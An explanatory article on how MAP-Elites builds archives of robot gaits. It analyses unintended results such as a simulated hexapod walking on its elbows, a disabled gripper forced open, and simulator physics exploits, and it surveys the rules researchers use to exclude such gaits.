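# Unintended gaits and simulator exploits in MAP-Elites archives of robot locomotion

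## How MAP-Elites builds an archive of robot gaits

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is a search algorithm that collects many good solutions to a problem, each of a different type, while most search algorithms return only the best one. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few measurable properties in which solutions should differ. The algorithm divides the range of those properties into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution it finds for each cell. Roboticists use it to build large collections of gaits (ways of walking) for legged robots, and some of these gaits are strange. In the best-known case, one cell was for walking without any foot touching the ground, and the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Other searches modelled on evolution have found movements that work only because the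 simulated physics is wrong.

Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the general algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. They contrast it with ordinary optimisation and with novelty search, which drops the score and rewards a solution for differing from earlier ones. MAP-Elites keeps the score, but each solution competes only with others of its own type. Researchers now call such methods quality-diversity algorithms. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes their aim as a collection of solutions that perform well and behave differently from one another, and *Time to Play* (2025), a study of robot locomotion, lists MAP-Elites among the most widely used.

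Cully, Clune and colleagues built the best-known archive of gaits, for a six-legged robot, or hexapod, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015). They call the archive a behaviour-performance map.

### The robot and its controller

The hexapod has three motors in each leg, 18 in all. One motor swings the leg forwards and backwards, and the other two raise and lower it. The motors are servos, and every 30 milliseconds the controller sends each one a new angle to move to.

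The controller moves each joint in a fixed, repeating pattern. The signal for a joint starts as a 1 Hz square wave, which switches the joint between a high and a low position. The amplitude α sets how far the joint moves, the phase φ sets when in each second the movement starts, and the duty cycle τ sets the fraction of each second that the joint spends in the high position. A filter then smooths the wave so that the joint does not jump.

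In each leg, one wave drives the swinging motor and another drives the second motor. The third motor receives the second motor's signal with the sign reversed, which cancels the second joint's tilt and keeps the lower leg vertical as long as the body is level. The 18 motors therefore make only 12 independent movements. Each wave has three numbers, so each leg needs six and the whole robot needs 36. Each number can take one of 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

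Cully and colleagues also wrote one such set of 36 numbers by hand for the tripod gait, which resembles the way insects walk. Three legs support the robot while the other three swing forward, and then the two groups switch roles. The 36 numbers specify full amplitude for the swinging joints, an amplitude of 0.25 for the lifting joints, a duty cycle of 0.5 for every joint, and a half-second offset between the two groups' lifting phases.

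These signals do not respond to anything the robot senses. The same rhythm repeats, and whether it makes the robot walk depends entirely on the forces between the legs, the body and the floor. The quality of the simulated physics therefore matters a good deal.

### Simulation, fitness and the duty-factor grid

The team ran the search in the Open Dynamics Engine, a physics simulator, using a simulated undamaged robot on flat ground. They weighed the body and every leg segment of the real robot and gave the simulated one the same masses. Their published simulator code, resibots' *robdyn*, is a simple C++ layer on top of the engine.

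Controllers compete on fitness, which is the distance the robot covers in a set direction in 5 seconds. The score does not include posture, energy use or joint wear, so a robot that drags itself along gets the same fitness as one that trots the same distance.

To sort the gaits, the team needed a behaviour descriptor, the set of numbers that decides which cell a solution belongs to. They wanted variety in how much each leg takes part in the gait, and what they measured was contact. At every 30-millisecond step the program notes, for each leg, a 1 if the leg is touching the ground and a 0 if it is not. The average of those readings over the trial is the leg's duty factor:

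$$x_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(t)$$

Here C_i(t) is the reading for leg i at step t, and T is the number of steps, at most about 167 in a 5-second trial. The duty factor differs from the duty cycle τ, which is a joint control parameter fixed before the trial begins. The duty factor is a result of the trial and cannot be determined from the controller's 36 numbers without simulating the robot.

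The team let each duty factor take five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells for six legs. A tripod gait, which keeps each foot down roughly half the time, belongs at or near the cell where all six values are 0.5. If the code assigns each measurement to the nearest of the five values, a leg that touches the ground for up to an eighth of the trial still counts as 0.

At least one leg has a duty factor of 0 in 11,529 of the 15,625 cells (about 74%). In 265 cells, four or more legs have a duty factor of 0, which leaves the robot at most two feet to walk on. In one cell, all six legs have a duty factor of 0, so no foot touches the ground. The grid includes these cells because it covers every combination of the same five values across six legs, not because anyone chose them individually.

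### The search, step by step

The archive starts empty. For the first 400 iterations the algorithm draws controllers at random, simulates each one and files it in the cell that its six duty factors indicate. If two of them fall into the same cell, the faster one stays. After that, every iteration runs as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of the stored controllers, or elites, at random. Every elite has the same chance.
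2. It copies the elite's 36 numbers and mutates the copy. Each number has a 5% chance of changing to a new value, drawn at random from the 21 allowed ones.
3. It simulates the copy for 5 seconds and records the distance and the six duty factors.
4. It looks up the cell for those duty factors. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell holds a slower controller, the copy takes its place and the old one is lost. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.

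Mutation changes fewer than two of the 36 numbers on average, and about one copy in six is identical to its parent.

Step 1 differs most from a conventional evolutionary search, which gives fitter solutions more offspring. MAP-Elites chooses parents without regard to speed, so the slowest elite in the archive is copied as often as the fastest. Speed matters only in step 4, where it decides between two controllers in the same cell. The first controller to reach an empty cell is stored, however slow it is.

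A mutated copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, which is how the archive grows. Mouret and Clune traced this in a test problem with small neural networks. Most elites came from parents nearby in the archive, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. Over many generations, though, lineages passed through widely separated regions. The search can therefore fill cells that random sampling would almost never hit, by reaching them through a series of neighbours. The hexapod archive presumably fills in much the same way, although its grid has six dimensions rather than two.

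Cully and colleagues stopped each run after 40 million iterations. At 5 seconds per trial, this is about six years of simulated walking, and it took a 16-core computer two weeks. Each run still tests only a tiny fraction of the possible controllers. With 21 values for each of 36 numbers, there are about 4 × 10^47 of them, which *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* compares to the number of water molecules on Earth. A run produces an archive of about 13,000 gaits, which leaves some cells empty.

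Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution belongs there, for instance when physical law forbids it, or because the search failed to find one that does. The archive does not distinguish between these cases. A full cell shows that some controller produced those six readings in the simulator, but not that a robot can walk in the way the experimenter pictured.

### What the archive is for

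The team wanted a robot that could recover quickly from damage. Engineers usually have the robot diagnose the fault and then switch to a prepared plan, which fails when nobody foresaw the fault. When the hexapod's speed drops, it tries a handful of gaits from the archive without diagnosing the fault, and takes less than two minutes to settle on one that still works. Cully has published the code for this recovery step and some finished archives.

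The archive is built entirely from simulations of an undamaged robot, but it prepares the hexapod for a broken leg because it already contains fast gaits that hardly use that leg. In one test the robot had lost its middle left leg, and good gaits remained in the grid columns where that leg's duty factor was lowest. This is a good reason to let the grid run down to 0, since deleting the zero columns to keep out odd gaits would also delete the gaits that a robot with a dead leg needs most.

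The user chooses the fitness and descriptor, which is not easy. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a variant of MAP-Elites that also checks whether each solution achieves the task. It describes finding the right combination of success condition, fitness and descriptor as the main difficulty of designing such a search. It judges a combination by whether it leads to a large and varied archive, but such an archive can still contain unintended gaits.

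### Three kinds of unintended result

An unintended gait satisfies the fitness function and the descriptor but is not what the experimenter had in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of surprising results from searches modelled on evolution. Its categories include fitness functions that did not capture what the researcher wanted, simulator bugs that the search exploited, and valid solutions that nobody expected. It lists the elbow-walking hexapod among the valid but unexpected solutions.

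A MAP-Elites user defines a fitness measure and a descriptor, and the descriptor can fail to capture what the user intended as easily as the fitness measure can. It helps to separate errors in the simulated physics from errors in the measurements taken from the simulation, because fixing one does not fix the other.

A *descriptor loophole* is a physically possible but unintended gait that arises because the descriptor does not measure what the experimenter meant it to represent. Suppose an experimenter sorts gaits by the average height of a camera at the front of the robot, hoping for a range from low crawls to tall, upright walks. A robot that rears up and drags its back end along the floor might fill one of the high cells. The camera height is measured correctly and a real robot could move this way too, so a more accurate simulator would not eliminate the gait.

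A *simulator exploit* is a gait that scores well only because the simulated physics is wrong. For example, if a programmer forgets to limit the force of the simulated motors, a controller that snaps all six legs down at once might throw the robot a metre forward. The archive would then list it as the fastest gait in a cell with very little ground contact. The real servos could not deliver that force, so the same controller might only make the physical robot twitch.

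A *measurement artefact* is an error in the measured fitness or descriptor, regardless of what the robot did. If the software calculates distance from a reflective sticker on the robot's back, and the sticker comes loose and slides ahead, a robot that never moved is recorded as having walked a long way. In physical tests, the hexapod's own camera-based distance estimate could be wrong by several metres, forwards or backwards, when damage made the robot flip over.

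Running a gait on the physical robot exposes most simulator exploits but not descriptor loopholes, which involve no physics errors. Detecting an artefact requires a second, independent measurement of the same trial. A lower speed on the physical robot is weak evidence of an exploit by itself, because no simulator is exact and ordinary gaits also lose speed on hardware. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and real scores the reality gap. A simulator exploit is a gait that owes its high score to the simulator's error. When the gap is moderate, deciding whether a gait is an exploit is partly a matter of judgement.

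Searches produce unintended results even without any demand for diversity, and many of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected come from searches that optimised a single score. Whether seeking every type of behaviour makes these results more common is disputed, and the rules above can support either answer. An algorithm that admits anything to an empty cell, and then copies it as often as its best walker, will keep oddities that a search for speed would discard. But in a search for speed alone, an exploit that beats every legitimate gait can take over the whole population, whereas in an archive it occupies only the cells that match its measured behaviour.

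A search that returns 13,000 gaits will return more strange ones than a search that returns a single gait, even if each gait is no more likely to be strange. A fair test would run both kinds of search on the same robot, in the same simulator and for the same number of trials, then compare the share of unintended gaits among those each search kept.

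## The hexapod that walked on its elbows

The hexapod archive has one cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The team that built the archive expected this cell to stay empty because walking without using the feet seemed impossible. Lehman and colleagues, including Cully, Clune and Mouret from the original experiment, report that MAP-Elites filled it. When the puzzled researchers watched a video of the gait, they saw the simulated robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

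The team had already told the story in *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, which accompanied the 2015 *Nature* paper. It was one of two anecdotes they gave when asked whether the algorithm had ever surprised them. In both versions, the team thought the 0% case was impossible, but the robot solved it by flipping over and moving on its elbows. The robot crawls in the earlier version and walks successfully in the later one. This may be only a difference in wording, but neither version gives a speed that would show how well the robot moved. The team also released a video of gaits from the archive, which ends with this one.

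The gait almost certainly appeared in the simulator. It is less clear how it met the conditions for its cell and whether a real robot could do the same.

### How a flipped robot met the requirements

Fitness depended only on distance, so a robot could earn it on its back as well as on its feet. With all six feet in the air, the robot had six duty factors of 0 and went in the all-zero cell. For other experiments, the team built a second set of eight archives, sorted by how much of the time the body pitched, rolled or turned to either side, but the duty-factor archives did not use those measurements.

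The design of the controller probably helped the hexapod walk on its elbows. The third motor in each leg keeps the lower leg vertical when the body is level, so the lower legs point straight up when the robot is upside down. The second motor's movement that would lift an upright robot's leg then presses the elbow (the joint between the upper and lower leg) against the floor. The first motor still sweeps the leg forwards and backwards. An upside-down hexapod therefore has six short legs that end at the elbows, and the 12 independent movements that drive ordinary walking can drive these legs too. This is an inference from the controller's design, not an analysis of the recorded gait.

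Because the controller repeats a fixed pattern, it cannot perform a separate flipping manoeuvre, so the same movements that tip the robot over must then carry it along on its elbows.

The robot starts the trial the right way up, so its feet presumably touch the floor before it flips. The gait still counts because, as Lehman and colleagues explain in a caption, the team ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation. They wanted to measure the limit cycle, the steady, repeating movement that a robot settles into, without the effects of its starting position. Any foot contact during that opening period therefore did not affect the duty factors. Ignoring three tenths of a second would remove 10 of about 167 readings.

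Ignoring the start of a trial is sensible, and it has closed a loophole elsewhere. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began to reward its movement. The hexapod trials also ignored the start, so the robot's flip did not count against it. If the distance measurement left out the start too, as the caption's wording suggests, the robot got no credit for ground it covered during that period. Its score would then have come mostly from moving on its elbows, which is evidence against the idea that a single lucky tumble filled the cell.

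### Which contacts count, and how many

The team's accounts differ on what counted as contact with the ground. In the 2015 paper, Cully and colleagues write that the program recorded whether each leg was in contact, while the 2018 account and the 2015 press material refer to the foot of each leg. If contact by any part of the leg had counted, including the elbow, a robot walking on its elbows would have had plenty of contact and would have landed in a different cell.

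The gait's place in the all-zero cell is therefore good evidence that the program registered contact only from the foot, or the tip of the lower leg, and that "leg" in the 2015 paper is shorthand. One other possibility is that the robot's back carried most of its weight while the elbows touched the floor so briefly that the readings rounded to 0, but this fits poorly with a description of walking on elbows. The word "leg" is also weak evidence by itself, since other details vary between the team's accounts. For instance, the paper gives 40 million iterations per archive, while captions in the press material give 20 million.

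The README for the simulator, resibots' *robdyn*, does not cover contact detection. Cully's README lists the program that built the archives, *map_elites_hexapod*, but does not describe how it sorts gaits. The contact test must be in the source files of one of those two programs. Chatzilygeroudis's newer *IT&E Hexapod Experiments* is no substitute, because it reimplements the team's method with a different physics simulator, and he warns that it does not replicate the exact *Nature* experiments.

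A similar uncertainty surrounds the word "zero". The program has to convert each measured duty factor into one of the grid's five values. In their description of the descriptor, Cully and colleagues list the values without giving the rule. Three common rules would allow different amounts of contact:

| Rule | Duty factors that count as 0 | Contact allowed per foot in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Take the nearest of the five values | up to 12.5% | about 0.6 seconds |
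| Split the range into five equal intervals | below 20% | 1 second |
| Round down to the next listed value | below 25% | 1.25 seconds |

Under any of these rules, a gait can fall in the all-zero cell even if the feet touch the ground. Even under the strictest of the three, a controller that repeats its pattern every second could put each foot down for a tenth of a second per cycle and still qualify. An upright robot that slid on its belly and pushed with quick taps of its feet could also have filled the cell, if it could move that way.

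The rule also affects how much the skipped start mattered. With rounding to the nearest value, a robot that took half a second to get its feet off the floor would have qualified even if the program had counted the start. If the program required exactly 0, a robot that began on its feet could have qualified only because the program skipped the start. Lehman and colleagues credit the skipped start, which suggests that the feet stayed off the floor after the flip.

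The elbow gait's six exact duty factors may well survive. The archive has to store the measured values, not just the rounded ones, because the damaged robot uses them when it searches for a new gait. Any finished archive that contains the elbow gait should therefore include them.

### Valid solution or specification gaming

Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow gait as an unexpected but valid solution, separate from the cases of misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs. The same category includes a digital organism that had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where the trail ended. It evolved a step counter and stopped at exactly the right place.

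AI researchers would probably also consider the label *specification gaming*, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues relate the misspecified fitness functions, but not the elbow gait, to the similar idea of reward hacking, a concern in AI safety about systems that score well in ways nobody intended.

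There is a good case for their choice. The team asked for the fastest gait in which no foot touches the ground, and the search found one. The robot covered the distance the program recorded, at least in simulation, and the account mentions no bug. More importantly, the gait did not replace anything the team wanted, whereas in a typical case of specification gaming the designer gets another behaviour instead of the desired one. The team had expected that cell to be empty, and all the upright gaits stayed in their own cells.

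The case against the elbow gait is that the team measured contact to learn how much each leg takes part in a gait. The robot appears to use its legs throughout the elbow gait, yet the archive lists it as a gait that uses none of them. In another caption, Lehman and colleagues describe the cell as one that required the robot to walk "without using any of its legs", and by that description the elbow gait does not belong there.

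Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. In one version, he scored them by how far the block that began lowest got from the ground. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. The creatures could raise that block without jumping, much as the hexapod could avoid foot contact while still using its legs. Krcah's error was in the score, which Lehman and colleagues classify as a misspecified fitness function, whereas the hexapod experiment's was in the descriptor. None of their categories covers a faulty descriptor, and they say only that the anecdotes "roughly clustered" into these groups. They put their other MAP-Elites anecdote, in which a robot arm forced open a disabled gripper, in the category for bugs.

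The wrong label could have practical consequences, though small ones. After each trial, a damaged robot compares the result with the simulated speed and adjusts its predictions for gaits with similar duty factors. The strength of the adjustment depends on the distance *d* between the two sets of duty factors:

$$k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\rho} + \frac{5d^2}{3\rho^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,d/\rho}$$

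Cully and colleagues set ρ to 0.4. Suppose the robot tries the elbow gait first and walks 0.2 m/s slower than predicted. For a gait that differs by 0.25 in the duty factor of one leg, k is about 0.75, so the robot lowers that gait's predicted speed by about 0.15 m/s. For a tripod gait, with all six duty factors at 0.5, the distance is about 1.2 and k is about 0.025, so the prediction hardly changes. Mislabelling the elbow gait would therefore mainly affect the predictions for other gaits with almost no foot contact. It could also make the robot waste a trial. A robot that has lost a leg may try gaits with a low duty factor for that leg, and the elbow gait would look suitable even though it may need the missing elbow.

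*Descriptor loophole* describes the case better than either label, provided that a real robot could move this way. The fitness function worked as intended, and the descriptor measured foot contact correctly but did not measure leg use. "Specification gaming" fits loosely, because the gait met the wording of a condition but not its purpose. The term is misleading if it suggests that the search returned this gait instead of a better one.

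### Speed, frequency and the real robot

Neither of the team's two accounts gives the gait's speed. The undamaged physical robot reached a median of 0.32 m/s with gaits chosen from the archives, and the handwritten tripod gait reached 0.24 m/s. The elbow gait might have been close to those speeds, or it might have barely moved the robot, because MAP-Elites keeps the first controller to reach an empty cell, however slow it is. That controller stays until a faster one with the same duty factors replaces it, and the elbow gait may have had few competitors.

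The accounts also omit how many archives contained the gait. The team built eight duty-factor archives in independent runs, and results can differ between runs. The gait would look like a predictable product of the grid and the controller if all eight archives contained an elbow walker, but more like a lucky find if only one did. Without the count, an engineer cannot tell from this case how likely the next run is to produce the gait.

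Neither account mentions a test on the physical robot, which would matter most in deciding whether the gait is "valid". The flip is the doubtful part, because the feet have to leave the floor for good within a few tenths of a second, and the same motors must then push the robot along from an unusual position. Cully and colleagues do mention that some kinds of damage make the real robot flip over, so it can end up on its back, but this does not show that it can get there quickly and keep moving. If the flip needed more force than the real motors can supply, the gait would be a simulator exploit and not a loophole in the descriptor.

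The team's 240 recovery experiments on the physical hexapod probably never happened to test the elbow gait. The robot first tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, then chooses by predicted speed plus a small bonus for gaits whose speed is still uncertain. A typical run took about three trials on the undamaged robot and about eight on a damaged one. The robot would have tried the elbow gait only if its simulated speed was among the highest or if other gaits had failed first.

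Even then, the robot might have recorded a success as a failure. It estimates its speed with a depth camera on top of its body, which would face the floor during an elbow walk. Flips sometimes produced distance readings that were wrong by metres, so the team replaced every reading below zero or above two metres with zero. This was a reasonable way to keep bad readings from misleading the search, but it also means the robot's own measurements could not reliably show whether an upside-down gait worked.

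The floor could also affect whether a gait worked. In the other anecdote in the *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, a gait that the team had tested many times stopped working after the university waxed the floor before a visit by well-known scientists. A gait that pushes with the elbows or drags the robot's back depends on friction between the floor and parts that weren't designed for walking.

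### What one anecdote can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists about digital evolution, the study of evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind the chosen submissions became co-authors. This helps a reader judge whether the elbow gait happened, because the people who ran the experiment told the story themselves, and Lehman and colleagues present the collection as fact-checked.

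The same procedure makes the collection a poor guide to how often such things happen. Researchers remember surprises and submit the ones that make good stories, and the editors then keep the best. If the all-zero cell had stayed empty, as the team expected, there would have been no story to submit. The variety of the 32 anecdotes shows that surprising results occur in many kinds of search. Lehman and colleagues argue that it also shows how common these results are, but selected stories cannot give a rate without a count of the searches that produced no surprise. Their proposed survey of how often researchers experience surprise would be an improvement, though it would not measure the share of solutions that are unintended.

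The team also examined gaits selectively within the archive. They watched the video of the elbow gait because it filled a cell that should have been empty, but they had no such reason to check the neighboring cells. In 24 cells of the grid, only one leg has a duty factor above 0, and in another 240 only two legs do. A robot that lies on its back and occasionally taps the floor with a foot could fill some of these cells without surprising anyone. The team published about 13,000 gaits per archive but told the story of only one, so the number of other upside-down gaits could be anywhere from zero to hundreds.

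This single case is enough to support two narrower claims. MAP-Elites can fill a cell that its designers thought impossible, and a low foot-contact reading does not mean that a leg is idle. The anecdote also supports the authors' advice that researchers should regularly watch their simulated solutions, since the video showed the team how this robot moved.

The case offers less evidence on whether demanding diversity produces more unintended gaits. The team did not report how many of the 40 million trials in a run flipped the robot over, and a search for speed alone may produce just as many flips and discard them. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by maximising a reward, has also produced robots that move on their backs.

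## Other reported cases and the rules used to reject them

Lehman and colleagues describe one other MAP-Elites case, in which the search also got around a restriction. The researchers had restricted the robot itself, rather than the grid as with the elbow gait. The robot was an arm, so the case does not involve walking.

### The gripper that could not open

Ecarlat and colleagues wanted controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Their archive used the position of the box where the hexapod archive uses foot contact. With a working gripper, MAP-Elites found ways to grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and ran the search again. One would expect the arm to be able only to push the box around after that.

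Some of the new controllers picked the box up anyway. In the sequence that Lehman and colleagues reproduce, the arm pushes the box towards its base, moves the gripper even closer to the base, and then sweeps quickly across the table. The impact forces the closed fingers apart, and they grip the box. The arm can then carry it to a wide range of positions.

This case fits the three kinds of unintended result only roughly. The search recorded the box's position correctly, so the descriptor was not the problem. The mistake was assuming that a gripper that cannot open on command cannot open at all. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a test on a physical arm. If the same blow would also force open a real gripper, the grasp is a loophole in the restriction, much like a descriptor loophole. If only the simulated finger joints were that weak, it is a simulator exploit.

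The demand for variety probably helped here. Pushing reaches some parts of the table more easily than others, so a controller that could carry the box would have reached empty cells. But a search with a single goal can also get around a restriction. Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1996 experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, who evolved neural networks to bring a simulated arm to a target point. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until it reached the target. The researchers noticed the fault because the search took five times as long as before.

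### Head walking, crawling and three-legged standing

Many papers on gait archives use a few standard simulated bodies instead of a model of a particular robot. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and the walker, an upright biped, move only in a vertical plane. The ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions.

*Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out a standard task for such bodies. The descriptor is the duty factor of each foot. The score is forward movement plus a bonus for surviving each step, minus the torque (turning force) that the joints use. The paper justifies the descriptor by calling foot contact "a good estimate" of how much each leg contributes. This is reasonable for a robot on its feet, but the elbow-walking hexapod is a counterexample. The torque term, which the hexapod's score lacked, penalizes violent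 movements.

*Time to Play* also distinguishes the gaits of the half-cheetah and the walker by duty factors alone. In those two tasks, it uses variety mainly as stepping stones to a faster gait. An odd intermediate gait does little harm because nobody intends to use it. In the ant task, the descriptor is the ant's position after 100 steps and the score rewards low energy use, so neither measures posture.

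*AutoQD* (2025) describes several odd gaits. Its algorithm learns its descriptor, so no one has to choose one by hand. One half-cheetah takes large steps on the tip of its front leg. Another tilts its head slightly downwards, so that a sizable part of the front leg touches the ground at each step. In two gaits on a different body, the robot sits on its back leg and crawls forward by moving its front leg.

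These movements are physically plausible, and nothing in the descriptions suggests a physics error. They are hard to call descriptor loopholes, because a loophole requires a descriptor that was meant to stand for something, and here the algorithm chose the descriptor. The researchers looked only at the best-scoring fifth of each archive, so the crawlers were among the better solutions, not leftovers from cells without competition. From that fifth, the researchers picked 10 policies (controllers) that were far apart in the learned descriptor and described the most noticeably different ones. This procedure favours striking examples, so it cannot show how common crawling was.

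*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) uses reinforcement learning rather than MAP-Elites, but it also searches for a set of different solutions. When the simulated walker received no task reward, some ways of encouraging diversity produced "head walking", which the paper calls surprising. Without an explicit diversity term, the walker learned still poses that resembled yoga.

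One of its comparisons tests the effect of a diversity term on a simulated dog trained to stand. Without the term, every policy stood on four legs. With it, the dog learned several ways of standing on three legs, each with a different leg lifted, and still earned a high reward. Diversity pressure caused this unusual but acceptable posture. It is sensible to want a dog that can stand on any three legs, for the same reason that Cully and colleagues wanted gaits that hardly use one leg.

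### Vibrating bodies and legs that could not bear weight

The clearest physics-engine exploits in moving bodies come from experiments that Lehman and colleagues do not describe as quality-diversity searches. In one, Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots built from cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

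The team fixed this by increasing damping on ground contact, raising the minimum robot size and changing the time-step calculation. Only the time-step change corrects the underlying error. The higher minimum size also excludes small robots that don't exploit the error, and the extra damping probably removes some energy from legitimate hops.

Karl Sims's simulated creatures exploited similar errors in the 1990s. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic propelled them through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

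Daly, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness for Free*, ran a quality-diversity search on a simulated soft biped made of five deformable squares. The search varied how strongly, how fast and in what order the squares expanded and contracted. The score was horizontal speed in either direction. The descriptors were "squish", the variation in the distance between two opposite corners, and "wobble", the variation in the body's tilt. The paper reports no odd gait and describes no rule for excluding one. Because the robot's shape was fixed, it could not lose body cells as Cheney's robots did. The search could still conceivably have found a fast vibration that slid the robot along, which would have fallen in an archive cell with little squish and little wobble. The results cover only speed, so a reader cannot tell whether all the gaits were ordinary or whether nobody checked.

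*Evolution of linkages for prototyping of linkage based robots* (Norstein, Ellefsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case. The team used MAP-Elites and two other evolutionary algorithms to design legs for a six-legged robot. Each leg was a linkage, a set of connected beams that a single motor turns. Their simulator calculated only the path of the foot and ignored weight, bending and collisions between beams. The team then built eight robots with LEGO legs from the MAP-Elites designs, and two could not walk because their legs were too long and frail to support the frame.

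Those two designs scored well partly because the simulator left out weight, so they are close to being simulator exploits. Oversized legs also appeared without diversity pressure. When the team scored designs by step length and lift, both MAP-Elites and the standard evolutionary algorithm, which optimised a single score, produced linkages too large for the robot. Only the third algorithm, which treated the two measures as separate goals, avoided the problem.

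### Rules about falling and posture

The simplest way to keep out odd gaits is to end the trial when the robot falls. *oIRL* (2020), a reinforcement-learning paper that does not involve quality-diversity search, describes a rule for the walker that ends the trial if the body's height drops below 0.8 or rises above 2.0, or if the body tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees). This rule prevents the walker from crawling or walking on its head. The upper limit would also stop a trial in which a physics error threw the body into the air.

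Under the basic rules of MAP-Elites, a controller whose trial ends early because the robot falls can still fill an empty cell in the archive, since it has covered some distance and recorded some duty factors. Ending the trial at a fall may even create a loophole. If the software averages foot contact only over the steps before the fall, a walker that pushes off at once and dives forward would spend most of its short trial in the air, and the trial would end before it landed. The archive would then list the dive as a gait with almost no foot contact.

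*Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) simulates modular robots, built as trees of circles and rectangles, that cross a two-dimensional landscape in the physics engine Box2D. A vertical line follows each robot at 0.02 units per time step, and the trial ends if the line catches up. This rule saves time on robots that do not move, but it does not test posture, so a robot can roll or drag itself along as long as it stays ahead of the line.

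*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses several scores for the walker with the same foot-contact descriptor. One rewards only the forward velocity of the centre of mass. Another, for "upright walk", also requires torso uprightness above a threshold of 0.3. A gait on the walker's back could do well on the first score, unless the simulator ends such trials, but not on the second. For the half-cheetah, the paper caps the rewarded speed at 2 m/s for walking and 5 m/s for running, so a physics error that drives the body faster than the cap earns no extra reward.

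Samuelsen and Glette (2018), in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, went further and based the whole score on how the robot carries itself. They simulated three four-legged robots and one six-legged robot in the PhysX engine, and sorted gaits by turning rate and forward speed. Because speed was already in the descriptor, the score could measure something else:

$$\text{Penalty} = 10\,SE_R + \overline{|\theta|} + 10^{-\bar h/0.05}, \qquad f = \max\{0,\,-5\log_{10}\text{Penalty}\}$$

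Here SE_R measures sideways movement, θ is the pitch of the body (its forward or backward tilt) and h is the average height of the body in metres. A level robot that does not drift sideways scores 10 if its body is 10 cm above the floor, 5 if it is 5 cm above, and 0 if it is on the floor. An average pitch of 1 radian brings the score to 0 at any height. The formula does not include roll (sideways tilt), so the pitch term would not penalise a robot that had rolled onto its back without pitching, although the robot might still lose points for height.

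Samuelsen and Glette also had robots that stayed on their backs. They did not restart the simulator between gaits, so if one gait flipped the robot, the next began upside down. They ended the whole run once the robot had been tilted or flipped for 20 evaluations in a row. Until then, the search scored controllers from a position in which nobody would start them. The scores were correct for those trials but misleading about the controllers, so the problem resembles a measurement artefact.

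### Rules about collisions, and their cost to a damaged robot

Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, offer the best view of what strict rules cost, because they repeated much of Cully and colleagues' experiment with such rules in place. They used a different six-legged robot and the PyBullet physics engine, but kept the six duty factors as the descriptor. The simulation stopped, and the gait received a speed of 0 m/s, in any of three cases:

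- two legs collided;
- the body touched the ground;
- a leg reached a singularity, a position such as full stretch in which it can no longer move its foot in every direction.

They introduced these rules to discourage unsafe gaits. The second would almost certainly have caught a robot that flipped onto its back.

Mailer and colleagues' controller further limited the gaits by moving each foot along a planned path that had to rise at least 5 cm in every step, whereas Cully and colleagues' controller sends a rhythm to each joint. Mailer and colleagues also set a fairly high friction coefficient of 0.7 between foot and floor, because high friction makes dragging slow and they did not want the physical robot to drag its feet.

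Mailer and colleagues chose the friction setting to prevent one kind of unwanted gait, but it gave the simulated floor more grip than the laboratory's polyester carpet. The physical robot's feet slipped on the carpet, which they attribute to gaits that relied on the simulated grip.

The collision rules affected how the robot coped with damage. Mailer and colleagues tested it in simulation with one or two legs locked in a raised position. With two legs locked, the adapted robot was slowest when those legs were next to each other. They attribute this to uneven weight and the remaining legs' limited ability to move and compensate. The archive held only gaits of an undamaged robot that lost its score whenever its legs touched, so no gait moved a working leg into the space beside the locked legs, even though it could now do so without hitting anything.

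Mailer and colleagues switched off the three rules while the damaged robot was choosing a new gait, so it could have dragged its body along the floor without penalty. But the search had given every such gait a score of 0 when it built the archive. In the published procedure, a gait with a speed of 0 still enters an empty cell unless the code removes it separately. Its predicted speed would then be 0, so a robot that tries the fastest predictions first would be unlikely to reach it. Even though the rules had narrowed the archive, the damaged physical robot walked about twice as fast after adapting as it did with its standard tripod gait. Nobody has measured how much allowing crawling gaits would have improved this result, because that would require a second archive built without the rules.

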